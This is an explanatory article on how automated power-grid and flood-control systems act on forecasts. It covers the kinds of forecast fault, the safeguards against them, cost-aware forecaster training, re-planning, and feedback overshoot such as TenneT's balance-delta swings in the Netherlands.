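# Safeguards against faulty forecasts in automated infrastructure

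## How machines act on forecasts

In forecast-driven control, a prediction determines what a machine does next. Grid operators use it to instruct power plants a few minutes ahead, flood authorities use it to close storm surge barriers before high water arrives, and data centres can use it to move computing work to hours when electricity should be cheap. In many of these systems, software makes the prediction, applies a rule to it and sends the instruction without human review. Because some predictions are wrong, operators add safeguards: checks on incoming data, certainty thresholds, human approval, limits on the action, backup controllers, and ways to undo mistakes. Each safeguard stops some faults but misses others, and each can delay or block the right action when the forecast is correct.

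### The chain from data to action

Automated infrastructure acts on a forecast in four steps. Sensors and records supply data, a model turns the data into a forecast, a decision rule turns the forecast into an instruction, and equipment carries out the instruction. At a storm surge barrier, the data are tide measurements and weather predictions, the forecast is a water level some hours ahead, the rule sets the level at which to close, and the equipment moves the gates. An error at any step will affect the gates unless a later safeguard catches it.

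The number of people involved between a forecast and the action taken on it varies. In *From forecasts to decisions*, a talk at a workshop on forecasting extremes in the power system, Strauss (2025) described three stages in the use of the same information. The first is a prediction that wind power in an area will fall by 2.5 gigawatts (roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors) between 22:45 and 01:00. The second is a prescription, or advice to request about 2.5 gigawatts of replacement power from 22:45. In the third, the software itself requests that power from particular gas plants. The forecast's accuracy is the same in all three. Strauss said the third stage was still in the future for a critical grid ("the day after tomorrow"), but parts of the grid already work this way on a timescale of minutes.

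### Why a power grid runs on forecasts

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, describes each interconnected grid as a single large machine whose generators all turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second there. The generators speed up when supply exceeds demand and slow down when it falls short, so frequency shows whether the two match. It has to stay within tight limits, but small mismatches are constant and mostly harmless, because when frequency drops, electric motors draw a little less power and speed controllers on the generators increase output.

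Those automatic responses can close only a limited gap. A larger gap needs other plants, and large plants must be started well in advance, so somebody has to forecast demand. *RTO in America*, a guide from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, describes two rounds of scheduling. A day ahead, the grid operator schedules production to meet forecast demand. On the day itself, it adjusts production, often every 5 to 15 minutes, as the weather or a plant failure changes conditions. Engineers call the decision about which slow-starting plants to switch on *unit commitment*. They call the instruction that sets each plant's output *dispatch*, and software recomputes it every few minutes.

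*Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) models the two rounds as linked optimisation problems. The day-ahead problem uses a forecast of net load (demand minus wind and solar output). The real-time problem uses newer information but is limited to the units that the first round scheduled. Better data on the day therefore cannot fully make up for a bad forecast from the day before, because some of the plants that would have helped are cold and cannot start in time.

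FERC illustrates its markets with three plants of 600, 300 and 150 megawatts. This example adds the assumption that the smallest needs a day's notice to start. If the forecast is 825 megawatts, the operator leaves the smallest plant off, because the other two can supply 900. If demand then reaches 975, the grid is 75 megawatts short and frequency starts to fall. The operator must either use *reserve*, generating capacity held back for such a case, or resort to *load shedding*, cutting off some customers so that supply and demand balance again. If the forecast is instead 975 and demand is 825, the small plant runs unnecessarily, and the harm is the cost of its fuel.

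Operators buy reserve to cover forecast errors in both directions. In the scheduling model of *Constructing Deployment Scenarios for Reserve Deliverability via Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026), upward reserve covers net demand above the forecast and downward reserve covers net demand below it. The two errors rarely cost the same, and *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) points out that standard accuracy measures such as mean squared error can miss the difference. A forecast can therefore score better on these measures without leading to better decisions. The same paper notes that operators in California may deliberately adjust their demand forecast, making it less accurate in order to get a safer schedule, for instance one with more plant available that can change output quickly.

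### Five minutes in Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes its procedures in unusual detail, so its market is a convenient place to trace how forecasts lead to automated actions. The market serves around 11 million customers across five regions, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *State of the energy market 2025* (2025).

A wind farm sends AEMO live measurements of its output, the wind speed and direction, and the number of turbines in service. According to AEMO's *Load Forecasting* (2023), a central forecasting system combines these with weather models to predict the farm's output five minutes ahead. The farm can instead supply its own five-minute prediction, called a *self-forecast*. Under AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024), the software treats the lower of the forecast and the maximum that the owner has offered as the power available. An optimisation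 program then computes a target for every plant in the market. The targets are sent electronically, and if a plant is on remote control, an automatic system moves its output towards the target.

According to Paul McArdle in WattClarity's *the Dispatch Interval in the Real World* (2025), the sequence from gathering the data to delivering the targets takes about 35 seconds. Plants receive their targets about 20 seconds into the interval the targets apply to. The demand figure comes from a separate calculation that involves machine learning, and the optimiser uses it as a fixed input.

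Corbet, in *A year-by-year look a changing times for "Gate Closure #3"*, found that the self-forecasts used in dispatch once dated from more than 90 seconds before the cycle and now date from about 10. A fresher reading of the wind gives a better forecast, but nobody could read the self-forecasts in that time, so the change also removed whatever chance a person had of noticing a strange one.

Even a working dispatch cycle leaves some errors. In a presentation for AEMO, Scott (2024) described how fast automatic frequency response corrects these errors, which the operator already measures every four seconds.

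### Which forecasts a person reads first

AEMO's five-minute forecasts of demand, wind and solar output go directly into the dispatch software. Staff pay more attention to the half-hourly demand forecasts, which look further ahead. They check these for plausibility every day and adjust any that look unreasonable. They also review a region's forecast when its error exceeds a set threshold for two half-hours in a row: 50 megawatts in South Australia and Tasmania, 100 in Queensland and Victoria, and 150 in New South Wales. However, the system normally produces these forecasts without any manual step too, so staff oversight is a weaker safeguard than requiring staff to approve each forecast.

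Price forecasts go mainly to market participants. AEMO, the Australian energy market operator, runs a look-ahead schedule every half hour under its *Pre-dispatch procedure* (2025) and publishes the resulting prices so that plant owners can decide what to offer and when. Each company decides whether a trader or a bidding program reads them first. Consumers' price forecasts may well go to a device. RAND, the American research organisation, describes software that shifts electricity use to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening. The use of water-level forecasts varies, because duty staff decide on closure at some flood barriers and software can start it at others.

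### Five kinds of fault

"The forecast was wrong" covers several different events, and a safeguard that deals well with one can be useless against another.

*Ordinary error* is the scatter that remains when everything works. For example, demand may be slightly above the forecast at noon and slightly below it at one o'clock. Nobody can remove this error, but operators use past records to estimate its usual size and set their reserve accordingly.

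*Steady bias* means that the forecast repeatedly misses in the same direction. Unlike scatter, which partly cancels over a day, bias accumulates, and a plan that reaches further ahead takes in more of it. Any error that persists from one interval to the next has a similar effect. *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (2026) simulated two dispatch methods for periods when net demand climbs quickly and compared the income that generators gave up by following instructions. One method optimised over 13 future intervals, while the other used current net load and a ten-minute forecast. In the median case, the 13-interval method did better with errors of 1% but worse with errors of 3%. The test used one stylised error process and a very simple grid, so the exact crossover point deserves little weight.

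*Bad input data* can cause a faulty forecast even when the model is sound. A wind sensor may fail, or a database may list a plant as available while it is in maintenance, an example Strauss gives. AEMO makes generators responsible for the accuracy of their measurements and requires them to repair failed data links as soon as possible, but the forecast may rely on false readings until they do.

A *software fault* is a mistake in a program or its settings, such as a wrong unit, a faulty update or a reversed sign. It can appear suddenly in a system that has worked for years, and the forecast error it causes can be any size. Past accuracy therefore cannot be used to predict how far off the next forecast will be.

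The last kind is *conditions unlike the past*, or *distribution shift*. A model learns from history, so its track record is a poor guide when the present stops resembling that history. Strauss's case is a drop in wind power larger than any in the training data. RAND warns of erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency that the data barely cover. The shift can also be slow. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and agencies from several other countries, lists the drift of industrial process models over time among its risks.

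An error in a forecast can also make its uncertainty estimates wrong. AEMO publishes a high demand estimate that demand should exceed only one time in ten. It calculates this estimate by multiplying the central forecast by a factor from historical data, so if a dead sensor makes the central forecast badly wrong, the high estimate shifts with it.

People can also cause any of these faults on purpose, by tampering with data, models or software.

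### False action and missed action

Any fault in a forecast does harm in one of two ways. In a *false action*, the system acts on a forecast of an event that does not happen. In a *missed action*, it fails to act because the forecast did not show an event that does happen. Strauss's software takes a false action if it calls up 2.5 gigawatts of gas plant and the wind keeps blowing, and it misses an action if the wind drops on a night when the forecast showed no drop.

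Most safeguards that make a system slower to act reduce false actions and add missed ones. Which error is worse depends on the action. Starting a spare plant unnecessarily wastes fuel, but failing to start it when it is needed may leave customers without power, so a grid operator should lean towards starting it. Load shedding is different because it deliberately cuts power to some customers, so a false action causes a blackout.

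The safeguards sit at different points on the chain:

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Before the forecast, or between forecast and decision rule | Rejects or flags implausible values |
| Confidence threshold | In the decision rule | Lets the system act only if the predicted probability, or the model's certainty, passes a set level |
| Human gate | Between instruction and action | Holds the action until a person approves it |
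| Override | Just before or during the action | Lets a person stop or replace an action that would otherwise go ahead |
| Limit | On the equipment or the instruction | Caps the size or speed of the action, whatever the forecast |
| Fallback | Alongside the main forecast or controller | Takes over with something simpler when the main one looks untrustworthy |
| Rollback | After the action | Returns the system to its earlier state |

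How well a safeguard works depends a good deal on where it acts in the process. A check on sensor readings can catch a dead sensor but not a biased model working from sound readings. A limit on the size of an action doesn't depend on diagnosing the fault, so it also restricts large actions that are correct. A human override, which some laws require for critical infrastructure, works only if someone notices the problem in time, and in a 35-second cycle the system will usually have sent the instruction before anyone can intervene.

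### A prediction of failure

*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, published by the consultancy Gartner in February 2026, is the best-known warning about such systems. It predicts such a shutdown by 2028. In its example, a misconfigured predictive model for a power grid classifies ordinary demand as a sign of instability, and the system then isolates parts of the grid or sheds load across whole regions or even countries. This would be a false action, most likely caused by a software fault. The Gartner analyst Wam Voster spoke of "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can access, a full simulated copy of the system for testing changes, and live monitoring with rollback.

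The announcement cites no recorded case and gives no probability or method for arriving at 2028. Gartner also sells advice on the subject. The mechanism is possible, but Gartner's example requires someone to have given a predictive model control of the switches that disconnect customers. The Australian cycle does not show such a link, because its demand forecast sets targets for power plants.

Recent blackouts offer little support for the prediction so far. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026), which draws on the International Energy Agency, sorts 15 major events of that year into seven categories, including storm damage, unstable voltage and maintenance work that set off a cascade. None of the categories is specifically for misconfigured AI or faulty forecasts, but one, "protection or control system malfunction", is broad enough that it could include a configuration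 error.

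## How a forecast error becomes a wrong action

How much physical harm a forecast error causes depends on how much spare capacity the system has when the error occurs. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues, 2026) simulated a microgrid in Milan, a small local network with solar panels, car chargers, a battery and one connection to the main grid. The simulation covered the same 64 days twice, using the same demand and solar forecasts but a different limit on the grid connection. Over the whole period, the microgrid failed to supply 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) with a 40-kilowatt (kW) connection and 279 kWh with an 18 kW connection.

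With perfect forecasts, the 64 days would have cost only €17 more on the smaller connection than on the larger one (€1,772 against €1,755). With the real forecasts, the difference was €972 (€2,859 against €1,887). The larger connection had compensated for most of the errors, because the microgrid could buy any electricity it had failed to plan for.

### Thresholds and margins

Many decision rules contain a threshold, and a forecast error then matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of it. In the three-plant grid described earlier, the operator starts the small plant if forecast demand exceeds 900 megawatts (MW). Suppose actual demand will be 975 MW. A forecast of 905 MW is 70 MW too low but does no harm, because the operator starts the plant anyway. A forecast of 895 MW is only 10 MW lower, but the operator leaves the plant off and the grid ends up 75 MW short.

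Operators keep a margin of supply above forecast demand so that ordinary forecast errors rarely cause a shortage. Suppose the margin is 500 MW and forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 MW. Supply falls short when demand exceeds the forecast by more than 500 MW, or 1.67 standard deviations, which happens in about 5% of cases.

Now suppose the forecast develops a steady bias and is 200 MW too low on average, with the same scatter as before. The bias uses up 200 MW of the margin. The remaining 300 MW is one standard deviation, so shortfalls occur in about 16% of cases, more than three times as often as before, even though the bias is smaller than the usual scatter. The same bias in the other direction would cut shortfalls to about 1% of cases, but the operator would constantly pay for 200 MW of unneeded capacity.

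An operator who knows about the bias can add 200 MW and return to 5%. But the bias is hard to notice because a 200 MW miss on any one day is well within the normal scatter. Averaging the errors helps, but it takes about nine independent errors before a bias of this size is two standard errors from zero, and more if errors tend to persist from one day to the next. The 5% also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Real errors often include more extreme values than the curve allows for, which is one reason operators use prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time.

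### When errors add up instead of cancelling

A grid operator cares about the total forecast error across many plants, which depends heavily on whether the errors have a common origin. Suppose 34 wind farms each have a typical forecast error of 10 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is 10 × √34, or about 58 MW. If all 34 forecasts are wrong in the same direction for the same reason, the total is 10 × 34 = 340 MW. One faulty weather model or bad software update is enough to cause this kind of error, called a *common-cause error*.

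If errors are normally distributed, a 150 MW reserve would leave the grid short about once in 200 cases when the farms' errors are independent, but about once in three when the error is fully shared. Nobody could detect the difference from a single farm's record, because each farm is still off by its usual 10 MW.

Ordinary errors lie between the two cases. If the errors at every pair of farms have a correlation of ρ, the typical total error is 10 × √(34 × (1 + 33ρ)) MW. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (Manoharan, 2026) gives a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between forecast errors in different European grid zones. The same correlation among the 34 farms would produce a typical total error of about 120 to 190 MW. Even a weak correlation can therefore make the total error two or three times as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

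Knowing how errors in different zones are correlated may still help the scheduling software very little. Manoharan gave the software two sets of possible errors, one that kept the historical correlation between zones and one that removed it by shuffling each zone's errors separately, which left their sizes unchanged. Planning with the true correlation saved at most 0.5% of the cost at realistic error sizes, and only 0.64% when the errors were made eight times larger. In the eightfold test, a standard correlation formula that understates how often extreme errors coincide did 0.9% worse than ignoring correlation.

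These results cover ordinary errors in past data. A software fault that affects every zone at once would hardly appear in such data, so the small savings are a poor guide to what such a fault would cost.

### How the cheapest plan uses up the slack

Scheduling software normally finds the cheapest schedule that fits the forecast, and that schedule tends to run the system up to its limits. Suppose a cheap plant can send power to a city over a line that carries at most 400 MW, and the city has its own plant with twice the fuel cost. Every megawatt sent over the line saves money, so the cheapest schedule loads the line to exactly 400 MW. If the city then uses 50 MW more than forecast, the line can't carry the extra power. Only the city's own plant can supply it, provided that plant is already running.

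A plan that loaded the line to 350 MW would have left 50 MW free, enough to cover the error. But an optimiser that treats the forecast as exact assigns no value to that spare capacity, and will leave it free only if the problem includes a reserve requirement.

Lines were normally full in Manoharan's model of nine European countries, and Germany's links with France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland were at their limit in nearly every hour. The model assumes that only a tenth of each line's physical capacity is open to trade, so this result is not a measurement of the real grid. In Milan, the battery provided the spare capacity. On the 18 kW connection, plans based on the accuracy-trained forecasts often ran the battery down to its minimum charge while imports were at their limit.

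### How an early mistake becomes permanent

An operator can correct a forecast error only with equipment that can still respond. The day-ahead model in *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* includes four physical restrictions on large plants. A plant must stay on for a minimum time after it starts and off for a minimum time after it stops. While it runs, it must stay above a minimum output and can change its output only at a limited rate.

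Each restriction prolongs the effect of a forecast error. If a plant with an eight-hour minimum run starts at 17:00 for an evening peak that never comes, it must keep running until 01:00, and the operator may have to turn down wind farms to make room for it. If a plant with a ten-hour minimum rest stops at 22:00 because the forecast showed a mild morning, it can't restart before 08:00, even if the morning is cold. A running plant that can add 60 MW an hour needs two hours to cover a sudden gap of 120 MW.

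A battery can respond within seconds, but not if its schedule is fixed. Saleptsis and colleagues set the battery's charging and discharging a day ahead in 15-minute steps. When the actual demand became known, the microgrid could only change its trade with the main grid, waste some solar power or cut off customers. It left 20 kWh of demand unsupplied, even though demand never exceeded 25 kW and the 40 kW connection to the main grid could always have met it alone. Under the model's equations, this can happen only if the battery is charging at the time, as the fixed schedule required. A simple rule to stop charging during a shortage would have prevented it.

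### Why it costs more to forecast demand too low

In the three-plant example, forecasting too high wasted only fuel. When the forecast is too low, the operator must buy emergency power or use fast, expensive plants, and in the worst case cut customers off. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026), a study of demand forecasts in California, notes that emergency power often costs more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

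With unequal costs, the best forecast to act on is no longer the middle of the range. Suppose an operator raises the planned level by one megawatt. If demand turns out higher than the plan, this saves the cost of being one megawatt short, C_under. If demand turns out lower, it adds the cost of one unneeded megawatt, C_over. It pays to go on raising the plan until the two effects balance, which happens when the probability that demand stays below the plan is

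q = C_under / (C_under + C_over).

If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the operator should plan for the 0.9 quantile of demand (q = 0.9), which demand exceeds one time in ten. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 MW, that level is about 384 MW above the central forecast.

The cost ratio is difficult to set. Hong and Lee tried to estimate it from Californian market prices and found that the yearly averages could give a q below one half, which would mean that operators should forecast demand too low. They conclude that market prices leave out part of the cost of unreliable supply, so they multiply the ratio by an explicit premium. The operator has to choose this premium, which is a policy judgement about how bad a blackout is.

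Unequal costs also explain why a model with a lower average error can lead to worse decisions. For example, two models might forecast demand for a town that always uses 100 MW. Model A is right in nine hours out of ten and 50 MW too low in the tenth, so its average error is 5 MW. Model B is always 10 MW too high, so its average error is 10 MW. If a surplus costs €10 per megawatt-hour and a shortage costs €1,000, the errors over ten hours cost €50,000 with A and €1,000 with B.

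For solar power, the dangerous error is the opposite one, because a solar farm that commits to more power than it can deliver leaves the grid short. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compared models using a penalty three times as high for committing too much power as for committing too little. One model had a larger root-mean-square error (a standard accuracy measure that weights big misses heavily) than a combination of several models, but it incurred lower penalties. The test calculated penalties for each hour separately and ignored storage, so it isolates the effect of unequal penalties but doesn't estimate the savings at a real solar farm.

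### Training a forecaster on the cost of its errors

*Decision-focused learning* applies this reasoning to model training. Normally, a training program adjusts a forecasting model's parameters to reduce the average error. In decision-focused learning, it adjusts them to reduce the cost of the resulting decisions.

In the Milan study, each training day had four steps. The forecaster predicted demand or solar output for the next day. An optimiser turned the prediction into a battery plan. A second optimiser applied the plan to what actually happened and calculated the cost. The program then worked out how a slightly different forecast would have changed the plan, and therefore the cost, and adjusted the forecaster to lower the cost. This calculation uses the chain rule, which multiplies three rates of change: cost with respect to plan, plan with respect to forecast, and forecast with respect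 to parameters. Training first aimed for ordinary accuracy, because the cost signal is too erratic when the first forecasts are very poor.

| Grid connection | Forecasters trained for | Average demand error | Cost over 64 days | Energy not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | Accuracy | 1.95 kW | €1,887 | 20 kWh |
| 40 kW | Cost | 2.41 kW | €1,815 | 0 kWh |
| 18 kW | Accuracy | 1.95 kW | €2,859 | 279 kWh |
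| 18 kW | Cost | 2.10 kW | €1,984 | 34 kWh |

The cost-trained forecasters were less accurate in both cases, but they saved 3.8% with the larger connection and 30.6% with the smaller one, mainly because they overestimated demand at critical times and so kept more charge in the battery. With the larger connection, the cost-trained pair was cheaper on only 37.5% of days but saved money overall by avoiding the few very expensive days. With the smaller connection, it was cheaper on 72% of days.

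An operator would probably gain less than the reported 30.6%. The study compares the new method with accuracy-trained forecasts fed to the optimiser with no safety margin, and adding a simple margin to the demand forecast might have achieved part of the saving. Demand at the site is also unusually hard to predict, with an average error of about 40% of average demand.

Manoharan's test started from a more cautious baseline. Both versions of the forecaster predicted an average and a standard deviation for wind and solar output, and the schedule relied on only the average minus one standard deviation. Cost-based training still saved 2.8% on a four-zone model of Germany, although its forecasts were 18.5% worse on a standard accuracy measure. On the nine-country grid it saved 3.3%, rising to 5.2% when the model had twice as much renewable power. Doubling the penalty for shortages reduced the 3.3%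 to 2.8%, so a higher penalty doesn't always increase the savings. In a separate single run, a 12% improvement in accuracy changed the cost by less than 0.1%. These results come from a model that plans one hour at a time and has no start-up times or reserve purchases, so it omits the hard-to-reverse decisions that make many real errors expensive.

Larger systems are harder to train on. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* used a standard test grid with 118 connection points and cut the time for one pass through the training data from about 39 minutes to about 10. Its main results on that grid are for speed and memory, so they don't show how much money the method would save on a grid of that size. Decisions to switch plants on or off are also hard to train on, because the chain rule needs gradual changes, and a small change in the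 forecast either leaves such a decision the same or reverses it. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* avoids this problem and leaves the operator's scheduling software unchanged. It combines forecasts from several providers, using the weights that would have given the lowest cost on past days.

Cost-based training shifts ordinary forecast errors to the cheaper side, but it doesn't protect against a failed sensor or a misplaced decimal. It also ties the forecaster to one set of physical limits. Saleptsis and colleagues trained a separate forecaster for each of the two connections. If maintenance cut a 40 kW connection to 18 kW overnight, the existing forecaster would still skew its errors to suit the 40 kW limit.

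### Forecasts that look safe because they are high

A forecaster can avoid underestimating demand by always overestimating it. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety". They tested several neural networks on two years of hourly Californian data and calculated how much extra capacity each would need to cover 99.5% of its under-forecasts. They also recorded each model's average bias and how often it forecast too high.

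After ordinary training, forecasts from one network, iTransformer, required extra capacity equal to 28.7% of the forecast. Hong and Lee retrained it to predict a range and gave the extremes more weight, which cut the figure to 13.8%. But the network's average bias rose from 109 MW to 1,862 MW, and it forecast too high in 79% of cases. The drop therefore overstates the gain in safety, because the higher forecasts already included much of the reserve. Adding a penalty for bias lowered the bias to 456 MW and kept most of the improvement, with extra capacity of 15.2%. But the same penalty raised the bias of another network, PowerMamba, from 480 MW to 2,027 MW.

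Average error alone would not have shown these differences. Two of the retrained networks had almost the same average error, 3.86% and 3.84%, but the first needed 12.8% extra capacity and the second 17.5%. For a forecast of 25,000 MW, that is a gap of more than 1,100 MW. Bias again explains part of the gap, because the first network tended to forecast too high and the second too low.

This warning is in some tension with the success of cost-based training in Milan, which also relied on forecasting too high. A deliberate bias is useful if it appears when a shortage would be expensive and if everyone who uses the forecast knows about it. An operator who doesn't know may add the normal reserve on top and pay for the same protection twice. An unbiased forecast with a separate, visible margin avoids that problem, and staff can change the margin without retraining the model.

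### How much re-planning repairs

Many controllers plan for a period such as the next 24 hours, carry out only the first step, then plan again with a new forecast. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. It should correct many mistakes, because forecasts usually improve as the time they predict gets closer, and the controller acts on the latest one.

*Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts* (Koepele, Wallington and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a controller for a university building in Zürich with solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and a heat store. The controller made a new plan every two hours. The forecasts were artificial, and each revision had a standard deviation of 10% of a reference value for that hour. Over a year, the system cost 14.7% more than the estimate from a plan that assumed perfect foresight. Some of that gap may have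 arisen because the controller planned only 24 hours ahead, but the gap widened as the forecast errors grew.

Most of the increase came from heat. If the building needed more electricity than expected, it bought the difference from the grid at 0.22 to 0.27 Swiss francs per kWh. It had no outside supplier of heat, so the heat store absorbed errors in the heat forecast until it was empty or full. After that, the occupants got too little or too much heat, at a penalty of 3 francs per kWh. The controller made this worse by planning to leave the store exactly empty or exactly full, and re-planning didn't fix the problem because every new plan also took its forecast as exact. Larger errors reduced the battery's value so much that the cheapest design usually had practically no battery.

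Forecast errors that persist in one direction are harder to recover from than errors that keep changing sign. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) simulates this persistence by making each error depend partly on the one before, since real errors tend to cluster. In the Zürich model, longer runs of errors in one direction disrupted the storage schedule and led to more unmet heat and purchases, although the effect was modest.

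A longer planning horizon doesn't compensate for a poor forecast. *The Impact of PV Generation Forecast and Multi-Objective Control Policy* (2026) tested a microgrid controller that repeatedly updates its plan, using horizons of 24 to 96 steps. With perfect or machine-learned solar forecasts, a longer horizon generally reduced the cost of grid power. When the forecast assumed recent conditions would continue, the controller hardly used the battery at any horizon.

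In another simulation, re-planning saved little without better forecasts. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control of Delayed Air-Conditioning Systems* (2026) compared a re-planning controller with leaving the air conditioning on all the time, which cost $480 a day. The controller saved about 0.4% with the forecasts available at the time and 3.3% with forecasts constructed afterwards. According to the paper, other approximations in the method may also have limited the savings.

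Re-planning is weakest against steady bias, because the new forecast contains the same fault as the old one. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, 2026) traces this through Brazil's hydropower system. The planning software there decides how much water to use now and how much to keep by comparing the fuel that the water would save today with the fuel it could save later. If the forecast predicts plenty of rain, the software values stored water less, so it releases more now and delays starting the plants that burn fuel. When the rain doesn't come, the software correctly records the lower reservoir level, but then it receives another optimistic forecast and does the same again.

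The official forecasts drift back towards the long-term average, so during a long drought they keep predicting a recovery. An earlier analysis by the same group had found them too high at every horizon from one to 24 months, over 14 years of data. To measure the effect, Brigatto and colleagues derived one operating policy from the biased forecasts and another from corrected ones, and tested both on the same simulated rainfall. The policy based on biased forecasts led to emptier reservoirs, later use of fuel-burning plants in the dry season, higher costs and a greater risk of shortage.

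Brazil's history fits this mechanism but can't prove it, because nobody knows what the system would have done with unbiased forecasts. During the droughts between 2013 and 2021, the grid operator and a government committee repeatedly ordered fuel-burning plants to run when the software had not scheduled them. In 2021 alone, these interventions cost consumers more than $3.8 billion.

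## When automated responses change what was forecast

A published forecast of an electricity shortage changes the shortage, because batteries and flexible loads act on the forecast. Planning software's forecasts of rain in Brazil have no such effect on the rain. If too many devices respond to a shortage forecast, they turn the shortage into a surplus, even if the data were sound and every device did what its owner wanted.

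### Three rounds with one battery fleet, then with three

Suppose a grid would be a constant 240 MW short without any response. Every few minutes, the operator measures the actual shortage and publishes it as the forecast for the next round. A battery fleet then supplies half of any forecast shortage or absorbs half of any forecast surplus. Each response replaces the previous one.

The table compares one such fleet with three identical ones. All figures are in megawatts, and negative numbers mean a surplus or charging.

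| Round | One fleet: forecast | Response | Actual shortage | Three fleets: forecast | Response | Actual shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 360 | −120 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 180 | −120 | −180 | 420 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 | 150 | 420 | 630 | −390 |

With one fleet, the swings shrink and the shortage settles at 160 MW, where forecast and outcome agree. With two, the shortage would alternate between 240 MW and zero indefinitely. With three, forecast and outcome would agree at 96 MW, but each round the shortage crosses to the other side of that level and ends up 1.5 times as far from it as before. Real batteries have a maximum power, so these swings would eventually stop growing, but they would continue.

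### When repeated forecasting settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general form. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the settings of a forecasting model, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that arises when people or machines act on that model's forecasts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. In the performative case, the model's expected loss is

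PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with the outcome z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures how bad the forecast was. Changing θ therefore changes both the forecasts and the outcomes that test them. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the outcomes that its own use produces, so retraining on those outcomes leaves it unchanged.

Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers. The first, ε, is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift when θ changes by one unit. The second, γ, is the least curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data pin down the best θ. The third, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the outcome or θ changes. Retraining always converges to a single stable model if

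ε < γ / β.

Repeated retraining settles on the stable model if εβ/γ is below one, because each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most this factor. If the condition fails, retraining can continue forever without settling.

In the battery example, θ is the forecast in megawatts. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Here ε is the devices' combined response per megawatt of forecast shortage, which is 0.5 with one fleet and 1.5 with three. Repeated forecasts therefore settle if the combined response is smaller than the forecast shortage.

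A stable forecast is accurate, but the grid may still be short of power. One fleet settles with a shortfall of 160 MW, while three would reduce it to 96 MW if they could settle. An operator therefore has good reason to want a strong response, as long as it remains stable.

One remedy is to change the published forecast more gradually. If the operator publishes the midpoint between the old forecast and the new measurement, the successive forecasts for three fleets are 240, 60, 105 and 94 MW, approaching 96 MW. But when a power station actually fails, the first forecast after the failure includes only half of the loss.

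### Gigawatt swings in the Netherlands

The Dutch and Belgian grid operators, TenneT and Elia, encourage this kind of response. A company that supplies more or less power than it scheduled pays or receives a price set for each quarter-hour, and it can earn money if its deviation helps the grid. TenneT publishes a signal called the "balance delta" every minute. It includes the volumes and indicative prices of the reserve in use, according to TenneT's *Balance delta*. Companies use the signal to forecast the quarter-hour's price, and many let software act on the forecast.

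In March 2025 Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, sent the national regulator evidence from TenneT that the response was overshooting. On one morning the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of about 1 GW between 8:00 and 10:00. Measurements from four large grid users showed them rapidly switching on and off at the same moments during those two hours, so weather is an unlikely cause. The typical gap between the one-minute imbalance and its quarter-hour average, a measure of swings within the quarter-hour, rose from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024.

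TenneT said the units reacting to the signal were faster than the reserve it could activate. By the time that reserve arrived, the shortage had become a surplus. The swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the whole European grid, and operators abroad had complained. Two industry associations, one for energy companies and one for storage, accepted that the swings were real and harmful but objected that nobody knew exactly which companies were causing them. The four sets of measurements support TenneT's account, but they don't show how much of the total swing came from responses to the signal.

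TenneT first tried publishing the balance delta five minutes late, starting on 3 December 2024, because it expected companies to react less to older information. In February 2025 it reported a slight improvement but said the swings were still more than it could manage. Spectral, an energy technology company, later found that quarter-hours in which TenneT had to use reserve in both directions were as common with the five-minute delay as with a two-minute one. According to Spectral, TenneT then reversed the change and began adjusting its dispatch algorithm instead.

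That disappointing result is plausible because a delay has two opposite effects. It may persuade some companies to stop responding, but those that continue are using older data and may keep discharging after the shortage has ended. Industry representatives argued for publishing in real time, so that companies could see the balance recover and slow down. TenneT agreed that this could prevent overshoot, but feared that some companies would use the information to create an imbalance they could profit from. TenneT's data catalogue now includes a high-resolution version of the balance delta.

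The other proposed remedy was to limit how fast a unit could change its output in response to the signal to 20% of its capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for units above 500 MW. TenneT chose 20% to match the speed of its automatic reserve. It had already asked companies to adopt the limit voluntarily, but several refused because their competitors might not comply. The industry associations pointed out that growth in capacity would eventually undo the benefit. For example, 5 GW of batteries moving at 20% per minute can still shift the balance by 1 GW every minute.

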